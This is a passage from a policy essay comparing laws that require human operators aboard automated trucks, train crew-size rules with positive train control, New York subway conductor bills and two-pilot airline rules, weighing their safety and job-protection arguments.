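| Colorado HB26-1286 | In the cab; in the driver's seat with hazardous loads | Monitor and intervene | No provision | Duty to monitor, with no checks or shift limit |
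| Minnesota amendment H3513A16 | Anywhere in the vehicle | Be able to monitor, take manual control or shut it off | No provision | No provision |
| Minnesota amendment H3513A17 | Permit decides whether a driver is needed | Respond to a request to intervene | A "reasonable amount of time", then a safe stop | No provision |
| Federal BUILD America 250 Act | Driver's seat at Level 3; aboard with hazardous loads or children | Hold a commercial licence (Level 3) | No fixed time | Monitoring counts as driving time |

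### Licences and working hours

Supporters of a short bill can reply that trucking law already regulates the driver. A commercial driver's licence shows that she can handle a truck, which helps if she has to take over. The licensing tests do not cover whether she can supervise an automated truck, understand how its software fails or stay alert with nothing to do. Federal rules also forbid commercial drivers to text or hold a phone while driving. This may be the existing rule that does most to keep drivers attentive, given how much holding a device delays a takeover.

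Federal hours-of-service rules let freight drivers drive for up to 11 hours after 10 hours off duty and require a 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving. The first required break comes many hours after vigilance has begun to decline. The rules also define driving time as time spent at the driving controls. Colorado's bill seems to allow the person in an automated truck to sit in the passenger seat. That person would be on duty but probably not driving, so the 11-hour limit might not apply.

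The phone rule has the same problem because it was also written for people who drive. A state could solve both problems with one sentence that treats the operator as the driver for these purposes, but neither AB 2286 nor HB26-1286 contains such a sentence.

### Leaving the details to regulators

A legislature can require a person in the cab and let an agency set the rules on seats, cameras and breaks, since the agency can more easily study the technology and revise those rules. On this view, criticizing a bill for omitting details that belong in regulations is unfair.

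This defence works fairly well for AB 2286. The Vehicle Code already lets the DMV add safety requirements for automated vehicles, including new licence requirements for their operators, and the DMV has used its powers to require training for test drivers. The defence works less well for HB26-1286, which does not direct any agency to write rules about the operator. The bill appropriated $14,357, including $10,400 to maintain and support a vehicle-services computer system. None of the money went to the State Patrol, although the bill required its chief to study the law's effect on safety and report by November 2030, before the requirement expired in 2031.

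The Assembly committee presented California's AB 2286 as a choice between trusting the DMV to decide when a truck could run without a person and reserving that decision for the legislature. The committee gave reasons to distrust the DMV, so it is odd for the bill's supporters to rely on the same agency to ensure that the person is useful. A bill could require the DMV to address attention and warning time by a certain date without dictating how. AB 2286 did not, which would have left the DMV free to address neither.

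### Minnesota's request to intervene

Two amendments to Minnesota's HF 3513, both drafted in March 2026, show how much wording can change the operator's job. H3513A16 (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026) would allow commercial service only with a safety operator aboard who is able "at all times" to monitor the vehicle and intervene by taking manual control or shutting it off. This gives the operator clearer authority than AB 2286 does, but it requires only that she be able to monitor the vehicle, not that she actually do so.

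H3513A17, a longer amendment from the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026), depends less on the person. If the driving system fails with a human driver aboard, the vehicle must prompt the driver to intervene. If the driver does not respond in "a reasonable amount of time", the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. An inattentive driver then causes an unnecessary stop instead of a crash, at least when the vehicle detects the failure.

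The amendment does not define a reasonable time. A fixed number of seconds might be worse, because a truck on an open highway can wait longer for an answer than a taxi in a junction. Officials could develop the standard under the amendment's rulemaking power, but not for trucks, because only passenger vehicles would be eligible for a permit.

H3513A17 also ties human supervision to evidence of how the vehicles perform. Before a company could run vehicles without a driver, an independent party would have to verify that the vehicles had worked on real streets in conditions such as snowpack and black ice. If the vehicles lacked that experience, the state could require more training time with a driver monitoring them. Companies would have to report near misses and disengagements every quarter, which would help officials judge whether the driver was still preventing accidents.

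The vehicle's authorised operator (normally a company) would also share liability for crashes with the manufacturers of the vehicle and its driving system, so an injured person could recover the full damages from any of them. This would make it harder to put all the blame on the human driver, though it would not prevent a criminal prosecution like the one after the Tempe crash.

### Federal rules and preemption

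The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill, would create the first federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May 2026. Despite that title, the full House never voted on the bill, and by November Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, considered a vote unlikely before the new Congress. Davis adds that Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point for negotiations in 2027.

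The bill requires a driver in the driver's seat of a Level 3 truck, which is designed to hand control back to a person, but generally not in a Level 4 truck. Time spent monitoring an automated truck would count as driving time, closing the gap in the hours-of-service rules. A committee with members from labour and industry would advise on training and on how many vehicles a remote or fallback driver can safely be responsible for.

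The bill might also affect state mandates. *Fong autonomous trucking framework provisions pass committee*, from Congressman Vince Fong's office, presents it as a federal framework over state laws that require human drivers. Fong, a California Republican, had introduced a separate bill in the U.S. Congress in 2025 aimed directly at overriding those laws. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* finds the committee's version much narrower. It would confirm that automated trucks are covered by an existing procedure that lets the Department of Transportation override a state safety rule stricter than a federal one, if the department finds that the state rule has no safety benefit, conflicts with the federal rule or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce.

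A company could not invoke this procedure in court by itself, and the department has rarely used it. If the department did, a state could more easily show a safety benefit from a driver-in law that put the operator within reach of the brakes and provided for breaks and attention checks than from one that merely required an operator to be aboard. But the department could still override an effective mandate if it judged the burden on commerce unreasonable.

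### The case for safety

The Teamsters argue that a human operator can deal with situations the software cannot. Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, who authored AB 2286, pointed to robotaxis that had stopped in the road, driven through emergency scenes and obstructed emergency vehicles. San Francisco officials listed 92 incidents over seven months. Aguiar-Curry argued that such failures could do more harm with larger vehicles.

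Many of these incidents are good evidence for having a person aboard, because a driver can respond to them without having been vigilant. She will notice that her truck has stopped across two lanes even if she would miss a subtler failure, and she can usually move it, talk to the police and set out warning triangles. According to the committee's analysis, truck drivers also carry fire extinguishers and sometimes put out fires, though its figure of 212,500 fires a year covers all vehicles.

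The claim that an operator would prevent high-speed crashes is weaker. The operator would have to be watching, realise that the truck will not respond, and have controls within reach. More than a quarter of the drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. None of the state driver-in bills ensures all three conditions, though Brent Taylor, a Teamsters official in Texas, called a human operator "common sense".

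Supporters also argue that nobody yet knows how safe driverless trucks are. In 2013 the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was lower. In May 2026 the industry association counted 145 million automated miles across every kind of vehicle, and Aurora's driverless trucks had covered less than half a million. The uncertainty justifies caution, but it does not show that an operator would be effective.

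Newsom answered that the DMV monitors the vehicles continuously and can suspend a permit. In reply, the committee cited the record of Cruise, a robotaxi company. The DMV allowed Cruise to extend its hours and raise its speeds despite repeated incidents. It did not suspend Cruise's permit until 24 days after a Cruise car drove over a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and it did so after discovering that the company had not shown it the whole video. At the time, companies with deployment permits did not have to report disengagements. This record supports closer supervision of the DMV and better data. AB 2286's annual disengagement reports would have provided that data whether or not anyone rode in the truck.

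The industry association argues that automated trucks remove human error, because they do not drink, text or fall asleep. The committee's figures suggest there is less error to remove among truck drivers than among drivers of passenger vehicles. In 2020 investigators recorded a driver-related factor for 32 percent of large-truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55 percent of passenger-vehicle drivers. More importantly, the association's argument supports automation but gives no reason to remove the operator, because the software keeps driving even if she falls asleep.

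The industry's argument about cost is better. Jenkins cites a University of Illinois study that estimated driverless trucks could reduce transport costs by 35 percent, and a mandate would presumably remove much of that saving. The association says HB26-1286 would "effectively" ban automated trucks in Colorado. If automated trucks are safer than ordinary ones, a mandate that discourages companies from using them could cause more crashes than the required operators prevent.

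Suppose, for illustration, that an automated truck with no one aboard has 30 percent fewer crashes than an ordinary truck, and one with an operator has 40 percent fewer. The mandate then prevents more crashes only if companies run more than three-quarters as many automated trucks as they would without it (0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75). If they run half as many, the mandate makes the roads less safe, even though each automated truck is safer. This argument fails if driverless trucks are no safer than ordinary ones, and there is still too little evidence to know whether they are. The committee replied that the bill permits automated trucks with a person aboard, which is legally correct but doesn't address the point about cost.

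Colorado's study could have had the same problem. If the industry had stayed out of the state, as it predicted, the State Patrol would have had no automated trucks to examine for its 2030 report on the mandate.

### The case for jobs

The Teamsters call driverless trucks an "existential threat" to their members' livelihoods. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's estimate that California's new rules could eventually put about 400,000 people out of work. The industry association says that the country is short of 78,000 truck drivers and that automation would fill the gap. It cites a federally funded study in which automating long-haul trucking increases total US employment by 26,400 to 35,100 jobs a year on average.

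These claims can partly be reconciled, because the economy as a whole can gain jobs while truck drivers lose them, and a displaced driver may not live near the new work or qualify for it. But if driverless trucks spread as widely as their makers hope, they will replace far more drivers than the shortage of 78,000. If they only fill vacancies, the union's estimate is much too high.

A driver-in law protects jobs directly and is easy to enforce, and the omissions in AB 2286 hardly matter for this purpose. Shippers and their customers bear the cost, and the law may preserve a job in which a skilled driver has very little to do. Newsom preferred to have his labour agency recommend ways to reduce the effect on workers, and the BUILD America 250 Act would fund training. Drivers might reasonably prefer a mandate, because it would keep them in paid work and retraining might not lead to another job.

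Job protection is an explicit aim of both AB 2286 and AB 33, which partly answers Crootof and colleagues' objection to mandates that present job protection as error correction. HB26-1286 mentions only illegal and unsafe driving, and its required study covers only safety. A legislature that wants to protect jobs could reasonably decide that the law is worth its cost, but it would then need to ask how many jobs the law saved.

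### Colorado's narrower alternative

Polis was open to a narrower requirement for a person aboard. According to the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026), his office suggested limiting HB26-1286 to vehicles such as oversized trucks, school buses and those carrying hazardous materials, but lawmakers refused.

Polis's proposal resembles the federal bill, which requires a person aboard when an automated vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children. A failure could be especially harmful in these cases, and the person has other tasks that don't require hours of watching the road, such as keeping children together after a breakdown or warning people away from a leaking tank. For hazardous loads, his version could also have kept the one clause of HB26-1286 that put the operator in the driver's seat.

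Sidley objects that excluding school buses from driverless operation might make them less safe than they could be, because the federal bill requires manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. That would follow if the person on board drove the bus, but if she only accompanies it, the children get both the automated driving and an adult, though at greater expense. The federal bill may not ensure that she could take over. Representative Jesús García offered an amendment in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) to require that the onboard operator be "properly qualified and licensed to operate the vehicle", which suggests that the draft did not already require this.

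For the Teamsters, the obvious drawback is that most freight is neither oversized nor hazardous. The narrower bill would have protected relatively few jobs.

### Remote assistants and technicians

In 2026 California enacted SB 1246, a law about the people behind automated vehicles, though it does not require anyone to be inside them. Newsom signed it on 30 September, and it takes effect in July 2028. Another union, SEIU California, sponsored it. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office, cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Emergency responders who tried to reach the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes.

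California's SB 1246 originally required at least one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles. By June 2026 the ratio was one to five, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), sets no ratio and instead requires enough staff to respond immediately whenever a vehicle or an official requests support.

The change probably improved the law. If 1,500 cars stall at once and each worker can help one at a time, a ratio of one worker to three cars leaves 1,000 cars waiting, and one to five leaves 1,200. On an ordinary night, either ratio might leave most of the staff idle. A duty to respond immediately addresses the delay directly. However, it is harder to check in advance than a headcount and, unlike a ratio, does not guarantee a number of jobs.

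Legislators also narrowed the licensing rules. SB 1246 distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the vehicle advice or a new goal. Early versions required both to be in the United States and hold a California licence. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the two jobs were too different for identical rules. In the final law, only remote drivers must be in the country and hold a licence valid in California. The opening findings still say that anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States to reduce communication delays. That reason is much stronger for someone braking than for someone suggesting a different route.

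The law gives these workers more definite powers than the driver-in bills give their operators. Companies must already answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle or have it moved. SB 1246 adds technicians, whom the company must send immediately after a crash or blockage and who must have the authority and ability to move or tow the vehicle. The manufacturer, not the worker, is liable for penalties, which can reach $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

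The information requirement is less realistic. The person answering the emergency line must have "situational awareness" of all the company's automated vehicles on public roads. In a fleet of 1,500, that person could know where the vehicles are and which have reported trouble, but could not follow what each one is doing.

SB 1246 deals with the stopped vehicles that make up much of the union's safety case, probably at a lower cost than putting a person in every cab. It does little about a truck approaching a stalled car that its software has not recognised. The truck will not send a request for help, and at 45 mph it would travel almost 2,000 feet in the 30 seconds the law allows for answering one.

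## Laws fixing the size of train crews

Railroad unions won laws of this kind long before the Teamsters sought them for trucks. In the early twentieth century, many American states passed full-crew laws, which set the size of a train's crew and the jobs its members held. A 1907 Arkansas law required most long freight trains to carry an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

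On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and kept water in the boiler, and the train could not run without him. He also watched the left side of the track, where the boiler blocked the engineer's view. Diesel locomotives, which had largely replaced steam by the end of the 1950s, have no fire to feed, but the railroads kept firemen on most of them under a 1937 agreement. These firemen still looked out from the left side of the cab, called out signals and checked the engines, and they could stop the train if the engineer collapsed.

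The firemen's union argued that having a second person keep watch prevented collisions, especially at crossings and in yards. The railroads called the job featherbedding, meaning pay for work that nobody needs. They pointed out that a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train and could keep the same lookout. If each person watches 60 percent of the time and their lapses are independent, two people cover 84 percent of the time and three cover about 94 percent. The fireman's lookout was real work, but on many trains it added little to what the brakeman could do.

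In August 1963 Congress averted a national rail strike by ordering the railroads and unions into binding arbitration. That November the arbitrators allowed the railroads to eliminate up to 90 percent of firemen's jobs on freight and yard diesels and let the firemen's union choose which 10 percent to keep. Firemen with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they retired, but the award did not preserve their jobs for successors. Those with less than two years' service could lose their jobs with severance pay.

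State full-crew laws still applied, and the railroads challenged Arkansas's. A federal trial court struck them down after finding that the extra men did little for safety. The Supreme Court reversed in 1968, in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad*. The Court considered the evidence on safety conflicting and held that legislators, not judges, should weigh it against the cost. It did not find that firemen made trains safer.

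### The federal two-person rule

The average train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed the current national crew-size rule. The engineer drives the train, and the conductor leads the crew, keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble.

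Some railroads have since begun to run trains with only an engineer. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, responded in 2024 with a rule requiring two-person crews. SMART-TD (2025), a union of train workers, says it had long championed the measure. The railroads' trade association called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary", according to *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)* (Lassen, 2024).

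*Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every train to have at least two crew members unless an exception applies. The largest railroads can run a train with one person only if the Federal Railroad Administration approves. They must submit a risk assessment and show that the operation would be "as safe or safer" than with two.

Smaller railroads need only notify the FRA and adopt certain safeguards to continue one-person service they had run for at least two years before June 2024. They can start new one-person service the same way if the trains don't carry specified hazardous cargoes, such as 20 or more tank cars of certain materials. The rule exempts existing one-person passenger services that had an approved emergency plan, as well as some urban rapid transit. The burden of proof therefore falls mainly on large railroads and those hauling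 dangerous loads.

The rule requires very little of the second crew member. While the train is moving, she may ride anywhere on it, including outside the engineer's cab, as long as she can talk directly to the engineer and perform "the duties assigned", which the railroad chooses.

Other rules give the conductor more power to stop the train. Federal equipment standards require an emergency brake valve within reach of the second crew member's position in most road locomotives, and railroads' operating rules generally tell her to stop the train if the engineer passes a stop signal. A conductor in the front cab can see the signals and usually has time to act, but one in a rear locomotive or a passenger car cannot see the signals ahead. The FRA justified its crew-size rule partly by arguing that a second person can notice and correct errors, yet the rule allows railroads to put her where she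 would miss many of them. Most freight conductors ride in front because of custom and the shortage of other places to sit, not because the rule requires it.

The crew-size rule also leaves it to the railroad to manage the conductor's attention. It does not limit how long she watches without a break or require anyone to check that she is watching.

The safeguards for one-person trains give a better idea of what the FRA expects a second person to do. A railroad must plan for six situations: a release of hazardous material, an accident, a derailment, a disabled train, an emergency responder's request to clear a blocked crossing, and illness or injury of the lone crew member. In the first five, the train has usually stopped or something has already gone wrong. For the sixth, the railroad must fit an alerter, which sounds an alarm when the engineer hasn't touched the controls for a while and stops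 the train if she doesn't respond. An alerter can detect a collapse, but a bored engineer can keep resetting it without reading the signals.

The FRA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* also considers trains that drive themselves. It describes a crew member who could apply the emergency brake after an automated system's error but would not be expected to operate the train. Tesla's safety monitors had a similar role, as they could stop a car but not steer it. This role suits trains better, because nobody can steer a train and stopping is usually the safest response. The main exceptions are places such as tunnels and bridges, where a stopped train may be hard to leave.

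### The FRA's evidence

The FRA based its rule mainly on longer and more complex trains, research on the mental demands of crew work, doubts about new technology, and public comments. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. The FRA also reported that the rate of accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, and their share of all train accidents rose from 38.5 to 45.6 percent.

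These figures are weak evidence for requiring a second crew member. The largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so one-person crews cannot explain any rise there. If anything, the figures show that many human errors happen even with two people aboard. One person working alone might make more errors, but a trend among two-person crews cannot show how many more.

The FRA received about 13,500 comments, and more than 98.5 percent supported the rule. That proportion reflects how well supporters organised more than it reflects risk, but some comments described particular events. A former engineer testified that when a small child on the track did not respond to the train's horn and bell, his conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to give the child a visual warning. Accident databases normally don't record deaths that conductors prevent in this way.

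In 2019 the FRA had reviewed much of the same research and withdrawn an earlier proposal because it had no reliable data showing that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state crew-size laws. Another appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the FRA had not addressed the safety concerns raised in public comments.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld the new rule 2–1 on 11 August 2026. The majority held that the FRA had explained itself reasonably and did not have to wait for enough crashes to be statistically certain. Judge Branch, dissenting, objected that the FRA had not identified any accident caused by having one crew member instead of two. She also criticised the FRA for leaving the second person's wages out of its estimate that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The FRA considered those wages avoidable because a railroad can apply to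 run with one person. But its lawyer told the court that it expected two-person crews to remain the norm, so most railroads that want smaller crews will presumably keep paying for larger ones.

As in 1968, the judges let a mandate stand without deciding whether the extra person makes trains safer. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit upholds full crew railroad regulation* predicted that the mandate's opponents would ask the full court, and then the Supreme Court, to hear the case.

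### How positive train control stops a train

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train when its engineer fails to. Congress required it on many main lines in 2008, a month after a commuter train near Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train. The commuter train's engineer had been texting, and the crash killed 25 people.

A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line, with its speed limits and slopes. It works out the train's position from satellites or track transponders, and it receives the status of signals and switches and how far the train may go, usually by radio. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance from its speed, weight and length. If a red signal is getting too close, the computer warns the engineer, and if she doesn't slow down in time, it applies the brakes.

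The computer must act early because trains take a long time to stop. A loaded freight train can need about a mile to stop from 55 mph, which takes roughly 130 seconds if it slows at a steady rate. Someone watching for missed signals has far more time than the operator had at Tempe, but only if she reacts to the earlier signals that warn of a red one ahead.

PTC also reverses the roles in the Tempe crash, because the engineer drives and the computer monitors. This division of work is better, since driving keeps the engineer occupied and the computer's monitoring does not get worse over time.

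The FRA says PTC is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into established work zones, and movement through wrongly set switches. It therefore covers many of the errors that a second person in the cab might otherwise catch. Suppose engineers make 1,000 such errors and conductors catch half of them. Without PTC, conductors catch 500. If PTC works 98 percent of the time and stops the train whenever it works, 20 errors remain, and conductors catch 10 of them.

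Errors that PTC doesn't catch can have severe consequences. The FRA noted planned and unplanned outages, startup failures, and other malfunctions. PTC also covers only about 57,500 of the roughly 140,000 U.S. route miles. Many smaller railroads run without it, and the crew-size rule most readily allows these railroads to use one-person crews. Their trains tend to be shorter and slower, which reduces the harm an error can do, but the requirement for a second person is still strictest where PTC already does more of that person's checking.

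PTC does not detect a child on the track or a car stalled on a crossing. A second crew member may see them, but on a fast line the train often cannot stop in time. A train that needs a mile to stop from 55 mph is still going about 48 mph after braking for a quarter of a mile. In a yard, where trains move slowly and workers walk among them, a second crew member keeping lookout can prevent a death. The firemen's union had a better case in yards than on an open main line.

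### Lac-Mégantic and Goodwell

In July 2013 an engineer working alone left a train of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes. Firefighters shut down the locomotive after a fire, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train ran down into the town. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes.

Supporters of two-person crews often cite this disaster, and it prompted the FRA to begin studying crew size. A second crew member could have helped set the hand brakes or questioned whether enough were set. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found many causes, including weak safety management at the railway, and could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. The accident concerns how a parked train was secured, not how anyone supervised automation, and a rule requiring a second person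 only while the train was moving would have made no difference.

A head-on collision near Goodwell, Oklahoma, in June 2012 supports the other side. A freight train ran past several signals and hit another, killing three of the four people aboard the two trains. The engineer had very poor eyesight and missed the signals. The conductor, in the same cab, could have stopped the train but did not. The NTSB named the conductor's disengagement from his duties as part of the cause, along with the lack of positive train control (PTC), which would have stopped the train whatever the crew did.

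The Goodwell conductor had authority, time and a view of the signals, but did not use them. His case shows that a rule can put two people in the right seats with the right controls without ensuring that they act, though one failure does not show how often conductors succeed.

### New York's subway bills

Most New York subway trains carry a train operator at the front and a conductor near the middle. In every session since 2009, legislators have introduced bills to require a conductor. The legislature passed one of them, S4091/A4873, in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December.

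The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the public authorities law* (2025) defines a conductor as someone other than the "driver, engineer or motorman". The conductor would "assist in the operation of the train" and be primarily responsible for opening and closing the doors and for "other safety aspects". The bill does not specify those aspects or give the conductor power to overrule the driver or the driving system.

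On lines with automatic train control, such as the L and the 7, a computer normally drives between stations. After the doors close, the train operator presses a control to start the train. The computer then accelerates, keeps a safe distance from the train ahead and stops at the next platform. The operator watches the track and the displays, brakes for people or debris, and drives by hand if the system fails. The bill excludes the train operator, who supervises the automation, from its definition of a conductor.

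The conductor, by contrast, checks the platform and closes the doors, and the train normally cannot leave until she has done so. In Baum and Laux's terms she is a gate, at least for departures. As the train pulls out, she watches the platform and can apply the emergency brake if the doors have caught someone. She therefore has real control over one of the main dangers to passengers, but none over the computer's driving in the tunnel, where she cannot see the track ahead or the train operator's displays.

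The bill's findings justify the conductor by the need for trained staff in emergencies and the threat of terrorism, and don't mention automation. That makes the bill more candid than a mandate that presents a bystander as a check on the machine, but it isn't carefully written. The findings give an average of more than 10,000 passengers per rush-hour train, several times what a train can hold. One sentence requires a conductor on every passenger train, while another requires one when a train has more than two cars "attached to the engine", although subway trains have no separate engine.

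The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S9586A* (2026) is narrower, requiring a conductor except where the authority may already run trains without one. Both houses had passed it by August 2026. The bill would allow existing one-person services to continue but would block new ones, however good the evidence for them became. The federal rule is more flexible because a railroad can try to prove that one person is as safe as two.

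Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Opposition* (2026), written for several groups, argues that the bill would waste much of the $10.4 billion that the authority's last two capital programmes set aside for modern signals. It says that 94 percent of trains in major transit systems carry one operator or none, and that the savings could pay for more frequent service. The memo overlooks the exception when it says the bill requires two people on every train. Its international comparison shows that one-person operation is practical on a large scale, but not that it would be as safe on New York's long trains and curved platforms.

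The union, Transport Workers Union Local 100, already has much of this protection in its contract, which limits one-person operation to a few services, such as short shuttles and some night trains. When the authority tried running the L with one person in 2005, an arbitrator ruled that it had broken the contract. The latest contract expired on 15 May 2026, and the World Socialist Web Site's *This should never have happened* (2026) reports that the authority's workers still had no new contract in September. The protection still applies because New York law generally keeps an expired public-sector contract in effect until the two sides agree on another.

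Hochul vetoed the 2025 bill as unnecessary, according to Reinvent Albany, and for now the contract supports her view. But the union could one day agree to fewer conductors in return for higher pay or retraining as train operators, whereas a statute would prevent the union and the authority from making that bargain without the legislature. A conductor who fears that her union will trade away her job therefore has a reason to want the law as well.

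### Comparing one-person and two-person crews

Nobody has good data on whether one-person trains crash more often. In 2019 the FRA thought one-person trains might even have contributed to the industry's improving safety record. American train accidents per mile fell by more than half between 1980 and the 2010s, while crews shrank. This makes it unlikely that each eliminated job had been preventing many accidents. But it does not show that smaller crews are safer, because railroads also repaired neglected track, installed more detectors and began testing workers for drugs.

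Comparing railroads in the same year avoids differences between eras, but one-person trains often run under easier conditions, which could explain a low accident rate. In the United States, one-person freight trains run mostly on small railroads, often at low speed and with few cars. One-person trains in the subway run on short routes or at quiet times. Foreign metros with one-person crews often have newer trains, cameras that show the driver the platform, or screens between the platform and the track, any of which could hide a risk from removing the conductor.

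The FRA's accident form recorded how many people worked on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab, which researchers need to know to judge whether a second person catches the engineer's errors. In 2015, for example, an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. Several crew members were aboard, but the engineer was alone in the cab. A researcher using the form would have classed this as a train with a full crew. The NTSB recommended in 2016 that the FRA add the number of people in the cab to the form. The Eleventh Circuit considered the recommendation of doubtful relevance, because the crew-size rule does not require two people in the cab.

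Even with perfect records, researchers might need a long time to determine whether crew size affects accident rates. Suppose trains with two-person crews have one accident from human error per million miles and trains with one-person crews have 1.2. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 430 million miles from each group, a large share of what all American trains cover in a year. A railroad could learn more quickly by counting smaller errors, such as missed signals and PTC interventions, and by assigning crew sizes at random on similar routes. Such a trial would carry little risk where PTC is working.

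### Evacuation, platforms and repairs

The uncertainty about driving errors matters less for work that clearly needs a person. If smoke fills a subway tunnel, the train operator may have to talk to the control centre, find out which way is safe and lead more than a thousand passengers along the track. Meanwhile, a conductor in the middle of the train can calm people and open doors, even if she wasn't vigilant before the emergency.

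Cameras and door sensors can take over part of a conductor's work at platforms. Britain's rail regulator has accepted that a driver can safely control the doors alone, given suitable equipment, procedures and training. Sensors may still miss a thin strap or a child's hand. The case for a conductor is therefore stronger at a crowded, curved station than at a straight one with platform screens, but a law that requires a conductor on every train applies equally to both. Some of these staff might prevent more injuries if they worked on the platforms instead.

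The second crew member on a freight train does their most distinctive work outside the cab. If a three-mile train stops because of a fault near the rear, the conductor may have to walk its whole length over loose stone to find the fault, which takes about an hour and a half at 2 mph. An engineer working alone would have to leave the locomotive to do this. Firefighters also told the FRA that a lone crew member might fail to give them vital information about the cargo or be unable to separate the cars. After a crude-oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, in 2013, a crew of several people helped keep the fire from spreading.

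Someone in a road vehicle could do part of a conductor's work for several trains, and might reach the rear of a long train sooner than a conductor on foot. Union Pacific has proposed moving conductors off its trains and into ground-based jobs to do this. Whether that would be as safe depends mostly on how far away the nearest conductor is when a train stops and, for example, blocks the only road to a hospital. The federal rule requires railroads with one-person crews to write down how quickly they expect help to arrive, but it sets no maximum time.

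## The rule that airliners carry two pilots

A rule requiring two pilots has a better chance of giving people real control than a rule requiring a train conductor, because aviation regulators prescribe the second pilot's controls, training and duties in much more detail. A railroad can seat its conductor anywhere on a moving train and choose her duties.

In the United States, *Composition of flight crew*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires airlines to use at least two pilots: a pilot in command, or captain, and a second in command, or first officer. A European regulation of the same name, which Britain has kept, covers flights at night or under instrument flight rules, which include nearly all airliner flights. It requires two pilots on every jet and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats.

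### The rules around the rule

American law makes the captain the final authority over the aircraft's operation and lets her break flight rules as far as an emergency requires. Both pilots have a full set of flight controls, and each can disconnect the autopilot with a button on her own control wheel or sidestick. The first officer has less formal authority than the captain, and junior pilots have sometimes kept quiet before a crash, so airlines train crews to speak up and captains to listen.

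Pilots get much of the information they need from training. Both must qualify on the type of aircraft they fly. An American captain must complete a proficiency check or simulator training about every six months, and a first officer at least once a year. They practise failures they may never meet in service, which partly answers Bainbridge's worry about fading skill. In the cockpit, each pilot's displays show the aircraft's speed, height and path, and which automatic modes are on.

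US rules address attention by requiring a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor the flight, following procedures set by the airline. This job grew out of a 1972 crash described in *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015). An Eastern Air Lines crew was so busy with a burned-out landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines then divided the work between a pilot flying, who handles the controls, and a pilot monitoring, who watches for problems and calls out altitudes as the aircraft nears them. These callouts give the pilot flying some evidence that the other pilot is paying attention. Colorado's truck bill included a duty to monitor but no equivalent of the callouts.

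Other US rules ban pilots from using phones and laptops for personal purposes at the controls. Below 10,000 feet, they also ban any activity unrelated to the safe operation of the flight. Duty limits generally allow eight or nine hours of flying on a passenger flight with two pilots, 13 hours with three and 17 with four, so that crews on long flights can take turns to sleep.

### Time in the air and near the ground

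No rule guarantees pilots a minimum warning time, but they often have time to respond when cruising. An airliner descending from 39,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute would take almost 20 minutes to reach the ground, while the Tempe operator had less than six seconds. Air traffic controllers also keep other aircraft away from the airliner, and there are no pedestrians or stalled cars in its path.

Pilots in cruise can therefore be inattentive for a long time without harm. Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On* describes a 2009 Northwest Airlines flight whose pilots, distracted by conversation and their laptops, did not answer controllers for more than an hour and flew past their destination before landing safely.

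Pilots sometimes have little time to respond. If a cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to put on an oxygen mask. Near the ground, a pilot may have no more time to react than a driver does. An airliner also cannot pull over as a truck can, so a person or an automated system must fly it until it lands.

### The campaign for a third crew member

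In 1948 US regulators required airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds to carry a flight engineer, who looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. They dropped the weight rule in 1965 and began to set the minimum crew for each new design according to the crew's workload. The criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations include how far the aircraft's systems can isolate failures automatically, and the possibility that a pilot becomes incapacitated.

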